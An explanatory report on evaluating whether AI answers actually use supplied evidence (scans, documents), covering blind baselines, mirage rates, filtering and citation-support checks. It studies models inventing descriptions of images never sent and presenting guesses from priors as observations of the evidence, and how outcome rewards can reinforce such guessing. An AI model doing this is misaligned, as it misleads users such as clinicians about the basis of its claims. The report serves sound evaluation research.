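# Training judges to tell evidence-grounded answers from answers produced on priors alone

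## Right answers that do not rest on the evidence

People often give AI models a question along with evidence, such as a scan, a contract or a page of search results. A model can answer correctly without using the evidence when the wording of the question or the model's general knowledge points to the answer. A judge, the person or model that scores the answer, has to tell whether it came from the evidence. This is hard because an answer based on the evidence and one produced without it can match word for word.

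The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" comes from a test set that Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built for their paper *Mirage*. The wording shows that there is a fracture and that it is in the chest, where ribs are the bones people break most often. A model trained on enough medical text can answer "a rib fracture" without seeing the image. If the X-ray does show a broken rib, and the model also describes a break in the outer part of the rib with the lung behind it fully expanded, the answer is right and the description sounds like a radiologist's, but none of it came from the image. Models produce such descriptions easily. *Mirage* includes a complete report, with findings and impression sections, that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote about a chest X-ray nobody had attached.

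A model's prior is what it can bring to a question without the evidence, including learned facts, typical answers, and cues in the wording. An answer is grounded if the model reached it by using the evidence, and prior-only if the model did not use the evidence and would have given the same answer without it. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a paper on a set of questions about medical scans, reports a case from an older collection. When asked "What disease is shown on the right lung?", the medical model MedGemma-4B answers pneumonia with or without the image, because pneumonia is such a frequent label.

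### The systems involved

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) defines a vision-language model as a pretrained language model paired with an image encoder. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and the language model processes these together with the words of the question and writes a reply. The language model has usually learned from an enormous body of text before it receives any image, so it can give a plausible answer to a medical question without using the image.

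In retrieval-augmented generation, the evidence is text. A search system finds documents that match the question, a program adds the best ones to the model's input, and the model writes an answer, often with numbered citations. The system that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) examine in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* retrieves short passages from Wikipedia and passes the best five to the model. Here too, the model may already have the answer from its training.

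A reward model is a network that engineers train to score answers, typically on many examples of people preferring one answer to another. They can then use its scores to train another model. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that follows written instructions and needs no further training. The instructions can be narrow or broad. In *Mirage*, GPT-5 only decides whether a response mentions a missing image or any uncertainty. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), a paper on training data for medical models, the judge receives an image, its source text, a question, an answer and the reasoning, and accepts or rejects the whole example.

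In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) explains that developers extract and check the final answer because labels for the intermediate steps are usually unavailable.

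### Correct or incorrect, used or not used

A model's answer can be correct or incorrect, whether or not the model used the evidence to reach it, and all four combinations occur. Pneumothorax, in which air escapes around a lung and collapses it, provides an example of each. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked several open models 864 yes-or-no questions about the condition. Half of the X-rays showed it and half did not. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, answered no every time. They were therefore right on 432 X-rays and wrong on 432, and the X-rays did not affect their yes-or-no answers in either half.

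| | The model used the evidence | The model did not use the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A model picks out the edge of a collapsed lung and answers yes. On a healthy film it would have answered no. | Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers no about a film without a pneumothorax, as it does about every film. |
| **Incorrect** | A model takes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung and answers yes. | Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers no about a film that shows a pneumothorax, as it does about every film. |

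An answer key can separate the rows of this table but not the columns. The wording of the answers is little help either. On films showing a collapsed lung, HuatuoGPT-Vision often wrote without hedging that the lung fields were "well-expanded", as a careful reader would write of a healthy film. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the general point that when a model has received an image, its output alone cannot directly reveal that it answered as if there were none.

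The columns are also less distinct than the table suggests. *VLM-in-Sandbox* (2026), on models that work over images with software tools, describes a model that misread an image overlay marking the rears of vehicles as arrows on the pavement and still gave the correct final answer. The image presumably influenced that answer, but the model seems to have been right by luck. Models can also use evidence to different degrees. A model may take from an X-ray only that it shows a chest, and fill in the rest from its prior. A judge needs to know whether the model used the part of the evidence that settles the question, such as the edge of the lung or the contract clause that gives the date.

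### Support and use

A judge that has the evidence can check whether the document or film supports the answer, as well as whether the answer matches the key. Support depends only on the evidence and the answer, not on who wrote the answer or how they arrived at it. Use is causal, meaning that the evidence affected the answer the model gave. A document can therefore fully support an answer that the model produced without using it.

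Wallat and colleagues draw this line for citations. Let A be the set of documents that the system retrieved, s a statement in the answer, and a the document that the answer cites for s. The citation is faithful if

- a belongs to A,
- a supports s, and
- a had a causal effect on s.

Some authors use "correctness" to mean support without the causal condition, and most evaluations before theirs measured only that. Others use "faithfulness" for what this report calls support.

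Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 praises the city's nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model had the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agrees, citing document 1 is still correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. The two citations look identical in the output. A model that merely matches the word "Berlin" may even cite document 2, which does not support the answer. A citation can also point to a document that shaped the answer but does not contain the statement.

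In systems that use what Wallat and colleagues call generate-then-retrieve, the model writes its answer before a search finds documents to attach to it. Those documents cannot have influenced the answer, however well they support it.

In other cases the causal condition is harder to pin down. Suppose a model learned the answer "Berlin" in training and also reads it in document 1. If the document is removed, the model still answers "Berlin", yet it may well have copied the answer from the document when the document was there. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. If someone alters the relevant passage in a faithfully cited document, they expect the model either to change its statement or to produce the same statement by a different process, for instance from memory. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could have answered without the evidence, but not quite that it did so.

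Many judges check only whether the evidence supports the answer. *OpenMedReason* gives its judge stricter instructions than most, telling it to reject reasoning that merely restates the question or would fit more than one option. That should catch lazy guesses. But every criterion concerns the text and the evidence, so a fluent justification written after the answer was chosen can meet them all.

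### Why an outcome reward pays for lucky answers

An outcome reward does not even check whether the evidence supports the answer. If priors alone give the right answer to 60% of the training questions, and each correct answer earns one point, a model that never uses the image collects 600 of the 1,000 points available on 1,000 questions. A rate of 60% is plausible. The questions that Lotfinia and colleagues assembled include 1,852 that ask whether a named finding is present, and the answer is yes for 1,102 of them, so always answering "Yes" scores 59.5%.

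Some rewards are more generous than that. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, train with

r = ½ × [the answer is correct] + ½ × [the answer is in the required format],

where each bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Under this formula the same blind model collects 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 of the maximum, provided that it formats its answers properly.

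Suppose another model does read the images, and gets the same 600 questions right plus 300 of the other 400. It earns 900 points, so the outcome reward does favour using the image. But the whole advantage comes from the 400 questions on which the prior fails, because reading the image earns nothing extra on the other 600. And if the model is still bad at reading images, and would be right only 55% of the time by relying on them, guessing earns more, 600 points against 550. Whether the reward favours using the image depends on the difference between accuracy with the image and accuracy without it, which Ye and colleagues estimate for each question as a measure of "visual necessity".

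Rewarding correctness alone also reinforces guessing within a single question. Ye and colleagues use a common training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes five answers, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the usual version, divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three of the five answers are correct, one because the model read the film and two by guesswork. If only correctness counts, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each correct answer then gets a weight of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.82, and each wrong one gets −1.22. Training therefore reinforces each lucky guess as strongly as the grounded answer, and because there are two lucky guesses, it reinforces guessing twice as much in total.

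If all five answers are correct, the weights are zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages the guess. This is rare here, because when a guess is right 60% of the time, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵, or about 91%.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) is about models that reason in writing and then draw a box around the object a user needs. Two responses with the same box earn the same reward even if their reasoning names different objects. The risk, according to the paper, is that training will reinforce the entire high-scoring response. In the X-ray case, training could therefore reinforce the sentence about what the film shows as well as the final answer.

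Training on worked examples has a similar gap. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that ignores the image can still come close to the lowest possible training error, and that the training data never contain absent or mismatched images from which it could learn to object. Asadi and colleagues suspect that people misjudge this kind of training because they imagine themselves in it. A person would have to look at the picture, but a model can draw on the large body of text it has already learned. This hypothesis fits a caution in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) that gains in accuracy may sometimes come from better use of language shortcuts rather than better perception.

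### What "the scan shows" claims

"The scan shows a rib fracture" claims both that the patient has a broken rib and that the answer came from the scan. If the rib is broken but the answer did not come from the scan, the answer is accurate but misleading. Asadi and colleagues use the term "false epistemic frame" for this kind of case, in which the model's text imitates the whole process of looking that would have led to the answer. The answer is misleading whether or not the model intends to deceive, because the statement about the source is untrue and the reader relies on it.

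Suppose 60% of patients like this one have pneumonia, and a real reading of the film is right 90% of the time, whether or not the disease is present. A positive reading then raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. If the model reports pneumonia for every such patient, its report carries no information and the probability stays at 60%. The doctor sees the same sentence in both cases, so will treat the patient as if the probability were 93%.

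A judge can encourage answers that do not rest on the evidence. *Teach-to-Reason* (2026) includes instructions for a judge of written reasoning about chest X-rays. The judge sees the radiologist's report and the official answer, and must mark down reasoning that openly reveals its writer saw them too. The motive is presumably sensible, since a model in use will have only the X-ray, but taken literally, the instruction favours reasoning that presents the report's contents as observations of the X-ray.

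A model can acceptably answer from knowledge if it says it is doing so. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. For example, one question in *RadImageNet-VQA* asks where the left renal vein connects. A model can answer "the inferior vena cava" without the scan, as long as it does not credit the scan. Asadi and colleagues are stricter and expect a model that has received no image to decline to answer and ask for the image. They are right when the question is about a particular patient, because knowledge of anatomy is not enough to tell whether that patient's rib is broken. An honest answer from priors to the fracture question would be that most chest fractures are rib fractures, and that this is a guess not based on the film.

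## Asking the question with the evidence removed

To find out what a model can answer without the evidence, a tester can run it twice on the same questions. The tester attaches the images, documents or recordings for the first run and removes them for the second, keeping the answer options, answer key and scoring rule the same. Accuracy on the second run is the blind baseline. If it is no better than random guessing, the wording of the questions and the model's general knowledge did not help. If it is close to the accuracy on the first run, the model could have earned most of its first score without the evidence.

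Details of the procedure affect the result. The tester can leave the image out or replace it with a gray rectangle, which keeps the layout of the input. The tester can also keep the prompt's references to an image or tell the model that there is none. Another choice is how to score refusals. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, marked refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4o as wrong. Under that rule, a low blind score can mean that the questions need the image or only that the model refused to answer.

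### Early blind models

Researchers have used blind baselines for about as long as they have trained models to answer questions about photographs. *VQA* (2015), which introduced a large early dataset of such questions, compared its full model with one that received only the question and one that received only the image. The image-only model got 28% of the open-ended questions right, fewer than a program that always answered "yes". *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) took the narrow gap between question-only and full models as a sign that the full models relied heavily on language.

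Two later projects changed the data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) paired each question with two similar photographs that had different answers, so no single answer could be right for both. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) rearranged the questions so that the common answers in training were no longer the common answers in the test. A model that had learned to answer "tennis" to every question beginning "What sport" could no longer rely on that answer, and every existing model tested lost a good deal of accuracy.

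Text tasks had the same problem. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise, which serves as the evidence, and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, recount that in 2018 Poliak and colleagues deleted the premises from a well-known dataset, and a model that read only the hypotheses still beat always guessing the most common label by 35 points. The people paid to write the hypotheses had worded them in ways that hinted at the right label.

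### Descriptions of images that were never sent

A blind baseline counts the correct answers a model gives without the evidence, but Asadi and colleagues also examined what models write when the image is missing. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from brain scans to license plates. Every question refers to an image that isn't provided. They sent each question by itself. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses in which GPT-5, as judge, found neither a mention of a missing image nor any uncertainty.

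All the models the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. When asked to identify the object in a non-existent astronomical picture, one model described Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, using a prompt that falsely listed one attachment. Diagnoses of disease together outnumbered normal findings and refusals.

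These results matter for anyone whose upload might fail, but they provide little evidence about how models treat images they do receive. Phantom-0 supplies no images, so every description is ungrounded, and a model could invent all 200 and still read real images carefully. The rate of invented descriptions also depends on the setting. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the API, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

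### How much accuracy survives

The second part of the study is a true blind baseline. Asadi and colleagues tested four of the most capable models of late 2025 on six benchmarks (fixed question sets used to compare models), three medical and three general. They removed the images but kept the prompts, which still included the instruction to answer from the image. They then divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

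They add that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts from a later experiment do not quite agree. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 correctly (32%) without the images and 68.8% with them, a gain of almost 37 points. The two experiments may have used different runs, but the claim about every pairing looks too strong.

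A larger difficulty is that the mirage score gives credit for luck. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions in the version they used. A model that is right 80% of the time with the image and tosses a coin without it has a mirage score of 50 / 80, or 62.5%, although it gets nothing from the text. Ye and colleagues remove this credit with a measure they call chance-corrected blind retention:

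retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with evidence − chance).

For multiple-choice questions, chance is the average of 1/k across questions, where k is the number of options in each. For free-form answers, chance is zero. The coin-tossing model now scores (50 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0, as it should.

Ye and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The table gives their results for the multiple-choice parts of five benchmarks.

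| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Plain ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK, which tests visual perception, and MathVerse, which tests mathematics problems with diagrams, have similar plain ratios. But guessing alone scores 37.7% on BLINK, because many of its questions have few options. The text adds only about 3 points to that, and the images add another 8. On MathVerse, the text adds 13 points over guessing and the images add another 7. So without the images, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-guessing accuracy on BLINK and about two thirds on MathVerse.

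The same correction lowers the *Mirage* figures. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) puts random guessing at 22.0%. GPT-5.1 got 456 of the questions right without images, or 43.8%, and 61.5% with them. Its plain ratio is 0.71, and its corrected retention is (43.8 − 22.0) / (61.5 − 22.0), or 0.55. For Gemini-3-Pro, the ratio falls from 0.47 to 0.22. GPT-5.1 still keeps more than half of its above-chance score without images, a much larger share than Gemini-3-Pro keeps.

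Corrected retention is unreliable when a model barely beats chance with the image, because the denominator is then close to zero. On one set of questions, Ye and colleagues got −2.4 for the open model InternVL3-9B, with a 95% interval from −18 to 6.5. Even the BLINK figure has an interval from 0.09 to 0.45. Retention also depends on the chosen chance level. On HallusionBench's yes-or-no questions, it is 0.79 if chance is set at zero and −0.26 if chance is set at one half.

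Retention can be much lower on free-form questions. On those in MathVerse, the same small model's retention was 0.34, about half the multiple-choice figure. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a model write new free-form questions for 540 images, aiming to make the image necessary. Without images, six open models scored between 1% and 9%. Their scores were similarly low on the original questions from existing benchmarks, so part of the blind accuracy elsewhere probably comes from the answer options. The comparison with *Mirage* is loose because these six models were much smaller and the researchers did not test the large commercial models without images.

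### Telling the model to guess

Many testers announce that the image is missing and ask the model for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with and without this announcement. In one run they sent the questions as if the images were attached, and in the other they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to guess from its knowledge and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with the announcement on all three benchmarks. In 23 of the 30 subjects in one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the announcement. It did worse in five and equally well in two.

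This makes the request to guess a weak control. Suppose a model scores 65% with images, 45% when the images are removed without notice and 35% when it is told to guess. A tester who relies on the last figure will credit the images with 30 points, although the model could get ten of those from the text. A benchmark designer who uses the guessing prompt to filter out questions answerable without images will miss those the model answers blind only when it isn't told to guess. Any blind score is a lower bound on what the model could score from the text alone, so a tester who tries several prompts should use the highest. Even naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on two benchmarks.

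Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in how people write such questions when it behaves as if it had an image. They may be right, but the guessing prompt also required a reason and contradicted the earlier instruction to answer from the image. Either change could have lowered the score, and the comparison covers only one model.

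### What a model can learn from the questions

An ordinary blind run tests a model as it is, so it does not show what the model could learn from training on the questions. Asadi and colleagues removed all the images from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, and trained a text-only model on 100,000 of its questions and answers. The model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

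The model cannot have memorized the questions before this training, because it was released about nine months before ReXVQA. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options go together. The comparison with radiologists is unfair because they had not studied 100,000 answered questions from the same source. The result is more a reason to doubt the test than the radiologists, since a high score on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

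Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for benchmark designers. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and rotate until they have scored every question. They then compare this score with the model's score before training. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, training on the text raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7, partly because the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, training brought no gain, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images, presumably from general knowledge.

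An ordinary blind run can miss this difference. Before training, the text-only model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5), but training raised its MMStar score by 5.4 points and its VSI-Bench score by 13.6. Models can learn such patterns without anyone intending it. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the VSI-Bench templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. A developer who saw only the first increase would think the model had become much better at using video.

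### Discarding the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to remove questions that models can answer without the image. They run every model in a comparison without the images, discard each question that at least one model answered correctly, and test all the models with images on the rest. With three models, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, the filter removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. It kept 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA.

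After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, or 37 of 240 questions. Random picks among five options would score 20%, or 48 questions, and slightly more if some questions have fewer options. The filter itself is a better explanation for this below-chance score than poor visual understanding.

B-Clean removes any question that at least one blind model answers correctly, even by luck. Suppose the text of a five-option benchmark gives no help at all, and three blind models guess independently at random. All three are wrong about a given question with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so the filter discards 49% of the benchmark even though nothing is wrong with it. With ten models it would discard 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real models often make the same guess, which reduces these figures. Still, the 77% that B-Clean removed from MicroVQA must include many lucky guesses as well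 as questions that give their answers away.

The filter also selects against the models' priors, because each model's blind answer was wrong on every question that remains. A model that cannot make out an image and falls back on its blind answer therefore always fails. If it did this on every question, it would score zero, compared with 20% on the full benchmark.

For a rough estimate, suppose GPT-5.1 reads a share x of the images correctly, whatever the question, and otherwise repeats its blind answer, which is right 43.8% of the time. Its accuracy on the full benchmark is then x + (1 − x) × 0.438. Setting this equal to 0.615 gives x = 0.32, so the model should score about 32% after filtering, with no change in its ability. It scored half that, so the surviving questions are probably also harder than average. Some may be faulty. Models rarely match a wrong answer key when blind, so a question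 with a wrong key tends to survive filtering, and models then lose the point with the image too. If 2% of the 1,042 questions had wrong keys, that would be 21 questions, and if all of them survived, they would make up 9% of the remaining 240.

Filtering can create a new shortcut. If 600 of 1,000 films show pneumonia and a model answers yes whenever it has no image, the filter removes those 600 and keeps the 400 films of patients without pneumonia. A different model that always answers no would then score 100% without looking at any films. Asadi and colleagues accept part of this point and warn against comparing the filtered scores with those of models that took no part in the filtering.

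They present the filter as a fair way to compare the models that took part, and note that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, though the changes were small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro by about ten out of 514. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after filtering.

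Research on text benchmarks had already given reason for caution about adversarial filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four datasets with 18 different models. Scores fell for nearly every model, but they fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the rankings shifted with the choice of filter. The remaining questions were disproportionately ones on which human annotators disagreed. MicroVQA was built in a similar way. Burgess and colleagues found that GPT-4o could answer 93% of an early version without images, so they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet help rewrite the questions until such shortcuts failed. GPT-4o then lost 41% of its accuracy, and three models not used in the rewriting lost 35–38%.

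Designers can guard against some of these effects by comparing each filter with the random removal of an equal number of questions, as Brown and colleagues do. Their hand-made filter for VSI-Bench removed 54% of the questions and widened one model's gap between sighted and blind scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. On MMMU, a similar filter did no better than random removal. *Mirage* has no such control. Even a well-made filter may miss some mirages, since *Mirage Probes* argues that cleaning the text is unlikely to stop those that do not come from patterns in the wording.

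### One image out of several

Removing all the evidence cannot expose a model that uses only part of it. If a question asks what changed between two scans and the model looks at only one, its accuracy will still drop when both disappear. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, therefore test models under three conditions: with all the images grayed out, with one visible, and with all visible. They average the middle condition over the choice of image and calculate

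recovery = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

If a model scores 40% from the text alone, 55% with one image and 60% with all of them, a single image provides 15 of the 20 points gained from all the images, a ratio of 0.75. The baseline is the model's text-only score rather than chance, so the ratio excludes whatever the model gets from the text.

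Cho and colleagues first audited 32,688 questions from 19 multi-image benchmarks and found that a single image or the question alone is enough to answer 24.2% of them. Their first filter was much stricter than B-Clean. It removed a question only if four models from different families all answered it correctly from one of its images under every rotation of the answer options, so lucky guesses were unlikely to get a question removed. Two stronger models then judged the remaining questions, and a person resolved their disagreements.

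Across 23 open models, the median recovery was 0.78 on questions that the audit had removed because one image or the text was enough, and 0.18 on questions that it had kept. This difference mainly confirms that the audit sorted the questions well. On the questions that need several images, 75–85% of the wrong answers from three models repeated an answer that the same model gave when it had only one image. A randomly chosen wrong option would have matched about half the time. These models apparently often base their answer on one image even when they are given several.

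### What a blind score leaves open

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly with the images, including 600 that it also gets right without them. On those 600, it may have used every image or none. The blind baseline measures how well a model can answer a set of questions from their text alone, not how it reached a particular answer when it had the evidence.

Srikanth and Rudinger found that a natural language inference model had mostly learned to use the premise, even though it could often have answered without it. A model that read only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, against 91% for the full model, which also read the premise. Many researchers would have suspected the full model of relying on the hypothesis alone. To test this, they picked examples that simple models had got right, many of them from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premises by hand to change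 the correct label. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer and failed. The full model was right on 76–90% of the edited examples for five of the six kinds of label change, and on 42% for the sixth. They call blind baselines, such as the hypothesis-only model, "agnostic warning signs".

A low blind score doesn't guarantee that a model given the evidence will use it properly either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset in which the researchers planted a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The pair of words gives away the label, but neither word does so alone. A model that reads only the hypothesis does badly, so the dataset looks sound, but a model that reads both sentences can get the label from the code words without using the meaning of the sentences. An image can contain such a cue too, such as a mark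 on the film that happens to correlate with certain diagnoses. A model that relies on the mark will fail the blind test, as a careful reader would, even though it doesn't use the part of the image that settles the question.

Testing each question separately reduces the uncertainty about which answers relied on the evidence, but doesn't remove it. To measure visual necessity, Ye and colleagues sample 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without it. If 12 are right with the image and 8 without it, the image raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, but the counts don't show which of the 12 right answers came from reading the image.

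## Checking whether the evidence supports the answer

A judge often has only one answer to score, along with the evidence the model received. It can still check support by comparing each statement in the answer with the evidence. Unlike with a blind baseline, the judge assesses every statement separately, and the model doesn't have to be run a second time.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a tenant gives a model a lease and asks about moving out early. The lease includes these clauses:

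1. The lease starts on 1 March 2024 and lasts three years.
2. Either side may end it on or after the first anniversary, with two months' notice.
3. The flat is on the second floor.
4. A departing tenant pays for cleaning.

The model answers that the tenant can end the lease on 1 March 2025 at the earliest, must give two months' notice in writing, and will lose one month's rent. A judge splits this answer into claims, finds the clauses that each claim depends on, and decides whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. It then combines the verdicts into a score. Clause 2 entails the notice period. The lease doesn't mention lost rent or written notice, and the model may have added these claims because many leases contain such terms.

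A natural language inference (NLI) model usually chooses among the three verdicts. It takes the clause as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and gives a probability for each verdict. Developers also prompt general language models to make this choice, which the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes as potentially more accurate and flexible.

A text-only NLI model cannot process images, so Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had people list the relevant facts for each image question in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. A judge model then checks that the answer covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. This is more lenient than requiring entailment, because a claim that the image neither supports nor contradicts can pass.

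A model's score also depends on the rule for combining verdicts on individual claims. Suppose the evidence supports 97% of a model's claims and each answer contains ten claims. Averaging over claims gives a score of 97%. If errors are independent, a rule that fails an answer for any unsupported claim passes only 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of the answers.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Under an older framework called attribution to identified sources, a statement passes if it is true based solely on the sources given for it. Gao, Yen and colleagues automated this kind of check in ALCE, a benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). A natural language inference (NLI) model makes each decision, and ALCE reports two scores.

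- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations entail it without that passage. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

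The table applies both to the lease answer, written as four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant can end the lease on 1 March 2025 at the earliest. | Clauses 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| The tenant must give two months' notice. | Clauses 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Leaving early costs one month's rent. | Clause 4 | 0 | 0 |
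| The notice must be in writing. | None | 0 | – |

Recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The first sentence relies on the start date in clause 1 and the anniversary rule in clause 2, so both citations are relevant. Clause 2 alone supports the second sentence, so citing the clause about the second floor is unnecessary.

ALCE's precision rule handles partial support badly. Suppose a sentence gives the notice period and the cleaning charge, and cites clause 4, which covers only one of them, and a summary page that covers both. ALCE marks clause 4 as irrelevant, although a reader might well want it. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes this kind of error and corrects it by splitting sentences into smaller claims before checking the citations.

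Gao and colleagues compared ALCE with human judgments using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for citation recall and 0.53 for citation precision. The automatic scores became less trustworthy when the researchers used them to choose answers. Picking the best of four answers by citation recall raised ChatGPT's automatic recall score by 8.6 points on one dataset, but the human score by only 4.6.

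### How far judges agree with people

Even a more capable judge such as GPT-4o often disagrees with people about whether a passage supports a sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 submissions to an annual evaluation of search-based systems. For each sentence, both judged whether the first cited passage gave full, partial or no support. They chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. They would have agreed on about 34% by chance, given how often each used each label, so kappa is roughly 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, while the human judges chose it for 35%.

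Agreement was 72% on a second set of topics, but there the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, which may have swayed them. The human labels are also noisy. One passage quotes a source who calls a singer "way less naive" than before, and the answer describes her as having become less naive and more discerning. The human judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support", which seems right. Another person who rejudged 537 of the pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges.

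A larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so random guessing scores 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a score of 77.6% for the general-purpose open model Qwen3-32B. According to Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026), the best published checker had reached 79.5% by November 2026, and their own commercial checker matched it.

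GauntletScore breaks each claim into parts and has several models check them. The benefit was largest on summaries of long news articles, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for one of its component models judging each summary as a whole. The full system was right about 15 claims that this model got wrong, and eight of those depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time. The full system was also stricter, accepting 81.9% of supported claims across the eleven datasets, compared with 89.1% for the single model.

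Even with these error rates, a flagged claim may well be supported. GauntletScore rejects 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 18.1% of supported ones. If 10% of the claims in a document are unsupported, it correctly flags 7.7% of all claims and wrongly flags another 16.3%, so about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. The checks are still needed because models hallucinate even when summarizing documents they have been given. Hobbs and Hinson cite the company Vectara's leaderboard for this task. In October 2026, the latest models from four leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

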